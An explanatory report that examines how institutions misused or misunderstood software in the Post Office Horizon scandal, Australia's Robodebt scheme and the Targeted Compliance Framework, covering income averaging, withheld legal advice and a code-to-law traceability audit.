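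Fujitsu's engineers could also change a branch's accounts from their own office. In Legacy Horizon, they could insert a transaction that looked as though someone at the branch had entered it. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support centre in the early 2000s, said engineers had remote access on the BBC's *Panorama* in 2015 and later in court. The Post Office responded to the programme by stating that nobody could edit or remove transactions once a branch had recorded them. At trial, Fujitsu's witnesses first disputed much of Roll's account but later corrected their own statements, and Fraser found that remote access had existed. This mattered to the prosecutions because the case against a postmaster usually assumed that only people in the branch could have altered its figures.

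Fujitsu also had the most detailed record of what had happened in each branch. To see it, Post Office investigators had to submit an audit record query. The contract covered 720 queries a year, and Fujitsu charged for any more. That would be one query a year for every 16 branches, even at today's count of about 11,500. When the Court of Appeal reviewed convictions in 2021, it found no sign in many cases that the Post Office had obtained this data before prosecuting.

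Even when investigators obtained the data, it could mislead them. In 2013 Helen Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office, looked into a disputed transaction at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. Horizon itself had reversed the transaction after a connection failed, but the standard extract made it look as though the postmaster had done it. Rose raised a concern inside the Post Office that the extracts did not make clear whether the system or the postmaster had reversed a transaction.

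### How little reached the people who relied on Horizon

According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Legacy Horizon arrived, and their complaints grew louder over the years. Many later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having problems. Some of those staff may have believed it, because they had no access to Fujitsu's error log and heard about shortfalls one caller at a time. Investigators generally told the inquiry that they had thought Horizon was reliable. They regarded a shortfall as a loss that someone had to account for, and usually asked whether the postmaster had taken the money or made a mistake.

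The managers' position is harder to excuse. By 2010, journalists and Members of Parliament were asking about Horizon, and the managing director asked Rod Ismay, who ran the department responsible for branch accounting, to write a response. Ismay told the inquiry that his instructions were to set out the reasons for confidence in the system. His review, dated 2 August 2010, concluded that Horizon was sound. It relied on assurances from the Post Office's IT staff and from Fujitsu that the system's logs were tamper-proof, that it had no "back doors", and that every entry therefore came from a branch. Ismay did not test the software or commission anyone else to test it.

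Ismay's review was circular because the Post Office relied on what Fujitsu said to judge whether Fujitsu's system was reliable. The postmasters' own records were the most obvious independent check. The review also advised against an independent investigation, partly on the grounds that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. Ismay wrote that the Post Office would have to halt its prosecutions if people thought it doubted its own system.

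Within about two months, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a fault in the new Horizon Online. If a postmaster cancelled one step while closing the accounts for a period and then carried on, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts, so the postmaster would believe that the branch had balanced. According to the notes of the meeting, the fault was estimated to have affected about 40 branches and £20,000. The notes also record concerns that it could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which postmasters were disputing its data. One proposed solution was for Fujitsu to write a correction into each branch's accounts, though according to the notes this might raise questions about tampering. The proposal implies that Fujitsu could add entries to a branch's accounts itself.

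On 8 October 2010, a member of the Post Office's security team emailed the notes to the head of its criminal lawyers. Seema Misra, a postmistress in Surrey, went on trial three days later. Her defence was that Horizon was unreliable, but her lawyers never received the notes. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021.

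### Whether ignorance explains it

The Post Office now attributes much of this to poor understanding among its leaders. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), its barrister said that the company's senior managers in the 1990s and early 2000s "had little experience and understanding of the IT revolution". They came to rely on Fujitsu and to believe that Horizon was reliable. Junior staff did not feel able to raise problems with their superiors, and departments did not share information about Horizon well. Some executives and board members apparently did not know that the Post Office brought its own prosecutions. Nobody had briefed new board members when the company separated from Royal Mail in 2012.

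Good evidence supports parts of this account. In July 2013 an outside barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, which undermined past prosecutions. According to the closing statement, neither the advice nor its substance reached the board, because the legal team did not fully understand its significance. This is plausible in a large organisation, but the statement is also advocacy. It asked the inquiry to consider the Post Office's structural failings when judging individuals, and a board is easier to defend if it never learned of the faults.

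The statement also undercuts the explanation that the Post Office simply failed to understand its software. It conceded that the organisation had developed "a mindset that saw it as an advantage not to keep postmasters informed" about system issues it had identified, and staff could withhold that information only if they had it.

The inquiry was satisfied that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that Legacy Horizon could produce false losses, and that the company nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The words "should have known" allow for culpable ignorance, since a manager may have been told nothing and asked nothing. For Horizon Online, the inquiry found that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office did know, but it did not say how senior they were. The first volume of the inquiry's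 report states these conclusions in its introduction and leaves most of the supporting evidence to later volumes, so it is still unclear which managers knew and which only should have known.

On this evidence, most of the failure came from people not using what they knew. Fujitsu's engineers knew about the bugs and about remote access, the Post Office's acceptance team knew about AI376, and its criminal lawyers received the 2010 notes. These people needed a duty to pass on what they knew, and it had to reach someone with the power to stop a prosecution because of it. More training or better manuals would have changed little. The Post Office told the inquiry that it now publishes known defects to postmasters within 48 hours of identifying them, and that it must itself prove that a discrepancy is a genuine loss and the postmaster's fault.

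The Post Office never had some of the knowledge it lacked about Horizon, because it had bought a service and the people who could read the code and diagnose its faults worked for the supplier, Fujitsu. Its senior managers do not appear to have understood the system even in 1999. Fujitsu's knowledge also had gaps. It did not establish how far the Dalmellington fault had spread until five years after the fault began. A buyer can close gaps like these by paying for independent tests, or by agreeing a contract that gives it access to fault logs and audit data with no limit on queries.

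Very little of the Horizon case looks like a gradual loss of understanding. Worden, a witness for the Post Office, compared Horizon with the older systems of large banks, which had "corporate amnesia" and parts that "nobody dares touch", and said that Horizon did not have either to the same degree. He had reason to be generous, but the dates support him on this point. Horizon had faults from the beginning, and people knew about them then, when the original developers were still around.

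The best candidate for a real loss of understanding is Capture, accounting software on floppy disks that some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for its users, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information on Capture when he first raised it. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. He added that the Post Office had since found grounds to oppose the first Capture appeal, so it may have had more information than it acknowledged.

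Horizon's early years fit Bovens and Zouridis's account quite well. By 2010 the case looks more like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, because people at the Post Office had seen the warnings and treated them as manageable. However, the engineers Vaughan studied believed they were following the rules, and it is not yet clear that everyone at the Post Office believed the same of themselves.

### The presumption that computers work

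A change in English law made it easier for the Post Office to prosecute without understanding its evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while Horizon was still being installed across the country. The Post Office had argued for a change in the law, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

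Since then, courts have applied a common-law presumption, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes as the assumption "that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary". The prosecution still has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. In practice, though, the presumption moved an important part of that burden to the postmaster:

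- The Post Office produced Horizon's figure and did not have to show that Horizon was reliable.
- The court presumed that the figure was right, so the cash must have gone missing.
- The postmaster could challenge this only with evidence of a fault.
- That evidence was in Fujitsu's error log and audit data, which most postmasters could not obtain and many did not know existed.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, told the Lords that repealing section 69 had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, made a similar point to the Ministry of Justice and noted that sub-postmasters could not meet the resulting burden.

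The old rule would also have affected what the Post Office knew. Under the presumption, the Post Office did not have to ask Fujitsu whether Horizon was working properly at the relevant branch on the relevant dates. To satisfy section 69, it would have had to ask, and somebody would have had to answer in evidence.

This is easy to overstate, because section 69 was weaker in practice than on paper. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective who was familiar with a shop's tills to vouch for them. A court might have accepted a similar assurance from a Post Office manager who sincerely believed in Horizon. The Post Office's failure to disclose evidence was a separate problem. Prosecutors already had a duty to give the defence material that might help it, which included the notes that never reached Misra's lawyers. If the Post Office had disclosed such material, defendants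 could have used it to rebut the presumption.

Another reason for the government to hesitate is that computers now produce evidence in a large share of prosecutions, so forcing prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow cases down. The technology news site DIGIT reported this concern when the ministry called for evidence in January 2025. But the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, said that accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked" could devastate people's lives, according to Computer Weekly.

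Reform has moved slowly since. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it. In the next debate, on 10 March, one peer said he had the impression that the responsible minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, rather than legislation. He complained that this would leave the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how a defendant could prove a glitch without access to the system that produced the evidence.

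The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, seems to have had other priorities. Computer evidence does not appear in its *20 March 2026 minutes* or its *12 June 2026 minutes*. In March, the chair said that a wider review of the criminal courts would occupy members for months. In June, members agreed that their rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption that a computer was working correctly is also common law, so the committee may not be able to abolish it. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, did not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence. In late 2026, the presumption appears to stand as it did when the Post Office was prosecuting.

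### The unfinished inquiry and the new supplier

The inquiry has published only Volume 1, which appeared in July 2025 and covers the effects on postmasters and redress. By October 2026, 87% of redress claims had been settled and the total had passed £1.7 billion, according to Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*. The other five volumes will cover Horizon's history from its origins, including the decisions that matter most for establishing what people knew and did not know. Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, wrote on 8 July that he would publish them together and was "still some months away". He must first let the people he criticises respond. NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, which collects headlines from other outlets, listed no new volume up to 1 December, but did list reports that the police investigation was focusing on 15 suspects.

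Branches still use Horizon. The inquiry said in Volume 1 that its early assumption that the current version was much more robust "may no longer be wholly justified", given evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters. BBC News reported that the Post Office has extended Fujitsu's contract to 31 March 2027 for £41 million. A contract notice from the Post Office allows for another six to twelve months if the handover requires it.

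Accenture, a consulting and technology company, is taking over the running of Horizon while it helps to build the replacement. The Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* describes a plan to transfer "the knowledge, ways of working and key people" from Fujitsu. Moving the people is consistent with Naur's view that knowledge of a program is held by those who work on it. The arrangement also shows how much the Post Office still depends on its supplier 27 years after the rollout began, because most of the working knowledge of its main system will pass from one contractor to another.

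Two other companies have contracts for the new system, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*. OneView Commerce will supply the software for branch counters, and Escher, whose Riposte software caused the Callendar Square fault, will supply a tool for setting up new types of transaction. The Post Office plans to introduce the system in phases and has not given a date for switching Horizon off.

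## Royal commission evidence on Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used tax records to identify and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It ran in several versions from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Its main fault was a division sum that anyone could check on paper, whereas Horizon's faults were hidden in a supplier's code. Government lawyers had questioned Robodebt's legality before it began. The scheme is therefore a good test of whether institutions do this kind of harm because their software is opaque or because they disregard what their own people know.

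A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. It heard from 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents before Holmes gave her overview of the findings, which is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, devised the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind the payments.

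### What staff used to check by hand

Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker in a year, and people on benefits declared their earnings every fortnight. For some years before 2015, Human Services had compared the two and treated a mismatch as a reason to look into someone's file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment:

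1. A compliance officer checked the file for relevant information.
2. The officer contacted the person to see whether there was a simple explanation.
3. If there was not, the officer required the employer to provide more specific details of the payments.
4. The department might then raise a debt.

The third step was important because the Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing in one fortnight gets help then. An annual total does not show how much a person earned in each fortnight. Officers did sometimes average a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

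Under Robodebt, the annual tax figure became the main evidence, and the department could raise a debt from it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. Recipients had to explain the discrepancy online, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not reply, could not explain the discrepancy or agreed that the annual figure was right, the system averaged it.

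The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, or about 289,000 for each year, compared with the 20,000 that staff had reviewed by hand. The predicted savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. The designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

### Income averaging with numbers

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits. She earns nothing during that time and declares this correctly. Under a simplified income test, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

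- Her employer reports A$2,000 × 13 = A$26,000 for the year.
- The system divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.
- On an income of A$1,000, her benefit should fall by (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450.
- She received the full benefit for 13 fortnights, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 × 13 = A$5,850.

Her true debt is zero. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435.

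If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the system could have spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to specify the financial year.

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone else with the same annual income. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, stayed on benefit all year and declared none of his earnings would owe A$450 for each of the 26 fortnights, or A$11,700, and averaging would produce that debt. The tax office's figure is A$26,000 for both people, so no program could distinguish them using that figure alone. The method is safest for people with steady pay and riskiest for people who move between casual work and benefits.

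The online system also had ordinary bugs, though fixing them would not have made averaging lawful. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name.

### How many people it reached

By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online version had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the scheme cost about A$565 million net, according to the commission's figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

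About four-fifths of the scheme's reviews came after its problems were public. Newspapers reported widely on wrong debts in December 2016 and January 2017. Holmes concluded that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by then, and thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at that point. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions of the scheme.

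### The legal advice and the Cabinet paper

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, because entitlements under the Act depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services raised this legal point in a briefing to two ministers and told them the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed on 20 February that the departments should develop the proposal and the necessary legislation.

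By 3 March, the draft Cabinet paper said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The planned number of reviews had not changed and the expected savings were similar, so Holmes found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that the proposal no longer involved averaging. She also pointed out that an honest paper would have had to propose a retrospective change to the basis on which people had already received their benefits, which Parliament and the public would have opposed.

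The 2015 pilots gave Human Services evidence of how often the system would resort to averaging. Only about 40% of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Holmes called this alarming because it implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce probably inaccurate debts. The department fully launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.

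### What staff and tribunals told the department

Some staff who had done the work by hand could see what was wrong. In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned that computer matching would lead to incorrect debts. According to a summary of her account, the errors had five causes, including double-counted income, and officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence people had already supplied. Within 15 minutes of hearing about her claims, the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply that did not address incorrect debts. A media statement dismissed her claims as incorrect, although the department was introducing a manual check that confirmed some of them.

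The next month, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, alleging that Centrelink was effectively "stealing" from its customers, The Northern Daily Leader reported. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions in which other staff told the commission that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. Those accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's email because staff wrote them years later, when the scheme was widely known to be unlawful.

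The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, gave the department a more formal warning when it set aside debts in a number of cases because an average could not by itself prove what a person had earned. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Under its arrangements with Social Services, it should have referred the decisions to that department so that officials could consider an appeal, which might have settled whether an average was enough to prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people challenging a debt could not find out that others had won with the same argument.

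In mid-2018, one decision did reach Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. Nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft. Holmes thought the practice of leaving legal advice in draft was "alarming", according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*.

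Two Federal Court cases ended the scheme. In the first, Human Services avoided a ruling on averaging by using other evidence to recalculate the applicant's debt as nil. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government then settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to that effect.

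### How the departments answered the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a chance to stop the scheme in early 2017. His office asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice. The department obtained a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. It sent the Ombudsman this opinion but not the one from 2014.

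When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation. They said Human Services had since resolved the legal concern by changing the process to let people correct the tax figures, but the proposal had included that opportunity from the start.

Holmes considered the explanation unconvincing even on its face, but the Ombudsman decided not to question whether averaging was lawful. He reported in April 2017 that the system's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers then used his report as proof that the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman raised the lawfulness of averaging again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 report.

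### Who understood the method

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had always intended averaging to be central to the scheme, and that in 2015 he misled two Social Services officials by telling them it would not be used. Yet the report also attributed his conduct partly to the "profound ignorance of social security law and legislation" in his department's compliance branch. The branch understood the arithmetic, but the people who understood the law worked mainly at Social Services.

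Some officials eventually knew about both. Paul McBride, one of the two people Withnell misled, told the royal commission that he later discovered the scheme was illegal but that stopping it was "not his responsibility", according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was ‘double-crossed’ on legality of robodebt* (2023). Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, also learned that Human Services had not kept its word. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she then intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

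| Group | Knowledge of the averaging | Knowledge of the legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance managers at Human Services | They designed it | Social Services had told them, but the branch knew little of the law itself |
| Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services | They examined it in 2014; Withnell told two officials in 2015 that it was gone | They raised it |
| Cabinet committee | Its paper did not mention averaging | Its paper said no legislation was necessary |
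| Frontline compliance staff | They saw the debts it produced | Some said later that they knew |
| Ombudsman | He examined the business rules | He had the 2014 advice, with a false explanation |
| People who received debts | Their notices did not explain it | They had no access to the advice |

What the most senior people knew is less certain. Holmes found that Campbell knew the Cabinet paper was misleading and stayed silent, according to The Northern Daily Leader. The anti-corruption investigation cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct, which is a narrower question than what she knew. It also accepted that Morrison had relied on his department's assurance that no legislation was needed. The paper was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers did not normally have time to recheck legal points their officials had approved.

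Nobody in the departments seems ever to have understood the legal basis for the 10% penalty. To charge it, officials had to conclude that a person had failed to report a change in income, and average income could not show that. Holmes found no evidence that anyone had considered the issue.

### Opacity or disregard

One reading of Robodebt is that people could not see what the system was doing. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that the harm would never have occurred in a system designed to uphold the law, with much more transparency and oversight. This reading is right about the recipients, many of whom could not work out how the department had calculated their debts, which made it hard to appeal. It is also right about the Cabinet committee, whose members approved the scheme without knowing its central feature.

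Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, could also have misled officials. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found that volunteers using a computer aid in a simulated flight task sometimes followed its wrong recommendations even though their training and reliable instruments contradicted the aid. However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found in Dutch experiments that people, including civil servants, did not follow an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's.

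Something like this bias may have influenced the original plan, because its designers trusted the computer's list of mismatches more than their department's experience of investigating them. They seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and staff had probably already recovered most of the money from the 20,000 most promising files in each year.

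Automation bias explains much less of what happened once the scheme was running. In the experiments, people can look at the contrary evidence and choose to follow the machine anyway, but Centrelink's officers had orders not to check. The system made no judgement about the law for their superiors to defer to, and lawyers had already told the departments that the formula might be unlawful. Holmes found that senior managers watched the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved.

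According to Wong (2024), in *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*, the Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the public service's code of conduct, found 97 breaches by 12 current and former officials and described experienced public servants who had become "blinded" to the risks. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, researcher Nataliya Ilyushina attributed the failure to poor human judgement about the limits of what machines can do. But the limit in this case was that an annual income total does not show when someone worked, and recognising that requires no knowledge of machines.

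Outsiders could also see that averaging produced inaccurate debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister in December 2016 to explain this, and it did not need the source code to work it out. Critics lacked the 2014 legal advice, which officials withheld, and the tribunal's decisions, which nobody published. Neither gap was due to the software's complexity.

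The evidence therefore suggests that disregard for the law was the main cause, particularly from 2017. Ignorance of the law does more to explain the early design, although the department responsible for knowing the law had already told Human Services about the problem. As with Horizon, officials mostly had the understanding they needed but did not use it. In Robodebt, the government's own lawyers had identified the central problem before the first debt notice went out.

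Bernard Murphy, the Federal Court judge who dealt with the class action over the debts, took a more charitable view in 2021. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that he had seen little to show they knew it was unlawful. Given a choice between "a stuff-up (even a massive one) and a conspiracy", he wrote, one should usually choose the stuff-up. This was before the royal commission had compelled anyone to testify, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission still quoted him five years later, after finding corrupt conduct by only two of the six people it investigated. His view leaves open the possibility that officials disregarded legal warnings, because a department can ignore a warning without a conspiracy if each official treats it as someone else's job.

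### The recommendations and the law in late 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions:

- Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review. Departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites, and they should make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.
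- Recommendation 17.2 was that it consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects, fairness and ease of use.

These would have helped people challenge their debts, but it is less clear that they would have stopped Robodebt. The Ombudsman was independent and examined the business rules, yet approved them. An auditor would also have needed the legal advice, and enough confidence to reject the department's explanation of it.

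Other recommendations dealt more directly with disregard. The commission wanted Cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether they needed legislation. It also wanted significant first-level tribunal decisions to be made public and officials to have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. The government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that, by February 2026, it had carried out the recommendations on legal advice in Cabinet papers and on the Ombudsman.

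The government has been slower to regulate automated decisions. In November 2023 it accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a comprehensive legal framework for automation. In July 2026 it chose the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. The information commissioner's office had found that only four of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

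Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would implement both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own plan, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no stage after its first day in parliament.

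The closest thing to an enacted general rule is a privacy requirement that starts on 10 December 2026. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, organisations will have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people, even where a person makes the final decision. The requirement covers part of what the commission wanted departments to publish, but it does not create an auditor.

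The government has continued to automate. In July, iTnews reported that a bill to reform disability insurance would let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. The bill passed in August, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026). *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that in October, officials were preparing to resume automated welfare penalties that they had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system.

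## A technical audit of Australia's welfare compliance system

While a royal commission was investigating Robodebt, another Australian welfare system was unlawfully cancelling people's payments. Parliament had changed one word of the law governing cancellations, but nobody had updated the software to match. This is an example of drift, in which code and law diverge without anyone deciding they should.

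Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has, since July 2018, set the penalties for people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, job applications or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the main computer system. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties. More than two-thirds of job seekers also have a government-contracted job-service provider that helps them look for work and reports them if they miss a task.

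A person moves through three zones:

- **Green Zone.** Everyone starts here. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit point and moves to the Warning Zone.
- **Warning Zone.** After three demerits, the provider interviews the person about whether they can meet their requirements. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds the person capable, they enter the Penalty Zone.
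- **Penalty Zone.** The first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

Providers can also suspend a payment in the earlier zones. Providers and officials enter information, such as a missed appointment, and the software applies most of the consequences. The *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), which DEWR commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte, found that about 641,000 people a month were subject to these rules in late 2024. Roughly 195,000 had a payment suspended that quarter.

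### From "must" to "may"

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reconstructed how the cancellations became unlawful. Originally, an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the Penalty Zone had to cancel the payment. On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. For example, an official could decide that someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day should not lose four weeks' income.

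In practice, the process stayed the same:

1. A provider reported that someone in the Penalty Zone had missed a task.
2. A Services Australia officer considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
3. If the officer was not satisfied that there was one, they recorded the failure in the computer system.
4. The system immediately cancelled the payment.

The new decision should have been made between the third and fourth steps, but the software did not allow for it and the officers did not make it. By July 2024, 985 of these cancellations had affected 964 people.

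| Where the rule is kept | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The official must cancel | The official may cancel |
| Policy and procedures | Cancel if there is no reasonable excuse | No change |
| Officers' practice | Decide only whether there is an excuse | No change |
| Software | Cancel once an officer records the failure | No change |

### How two agencies missed it

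DEWR's policy staff wanted the amendment to give existing practice better legal support, so they planned no changes to the process. They understood the software and assumed that the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automated. The lawyers understood the discretion in the new wording, which they told the Ombudsman was "never designed to support automation of decisions". They assumed that the policy staff understood the effect of the wording too, so nobody connected the discretion with the automation.

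Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021. After seeing a draft of the bill, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" for the agencies to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR said in an email that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view. The government introduced the bill a month later.

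Both agencies had quality checks, but none reliably compared the software with the law. DEWR tested whether the code matched its business rules, which were out of date. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but they assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. A cancellation that followed the usual process would pass, just as the wrong payments did in the invented benefit described earlier.

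The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to issue rules protecting people who used digital employment services, including rules on transparency and bias. DEWR drafted the rules but put them on hold after the report on Robodebt, another automated welfare scheme, to make them consistent with the government's planned framework for automated decisions. The secretary had still not issued them in August 2025.

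### Ten months to stop

The error came to light by chance in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue raised it. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. The lawyers finalised their advice that September.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as the lawyers raised the issue, but thought the March draft gave DEWR enough information to do so. By waiting, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. It did not announce the pause at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November.

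Neither agency seems to have known before September 2023 that the cancellations were unlawful, so they had never had this understanding, rather than having lost it. DEWR knew after that, and certainly after the March draft, but was slow to act on it.

On 24 September 2024, DEWR paused a different kind of cancellation, for people who had not got back in touch with their provider within four weeks, but the system cancelled another 45 people's payments on this ground between October and December. The department blamed errors in its internal processes and added daily manual checks, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025). One of Deloitte's urgent recommendations was to block DEWR's system from sending Services Australia any cancellation that the secretary had paused.

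### Tracing the rules

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to find out whether the system did what law and policy required. Deloitte's main test was traceability. It read the legislation and policy, mapped the routes a claimant could take, interviewed staff and examined a sample of cases. Its technical reviewers read part of the code and tried to connect it to the department's written requirements, partly with an AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

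The audit found very little that connected the law to the code. DEWR supplied documents listing more than 370 business rules, but these did not consistently identify the law or policy behind each one. The documents also mixed rules about claimants, such as sending someone to an assessment after five demerits, with rules that only kept the software working, such as the order in which two databases update. Only the first kind needs a legal basis, so anyone checking the list against the Act would first have to separate the two.

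The department had no complete diagram of the system. To explain what had happened to one person, its staff had to work backwards from the software and that person's records.

Deloitte called the lack of traceability "overwhelmingly, the most significant root cause" of the framework's problems. It named several others:

- The original designers had translated law and policy into software badly in 2018.
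- Programmers had made many later changes by hard-coding them, which means writing an exception directly into the program instead of changing the separate set of rules it was designed to use. This left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code.
- The system had no dedicated maintenance budget and no long-term plan.
- DEWR did not consistently follow its own testing procedures.
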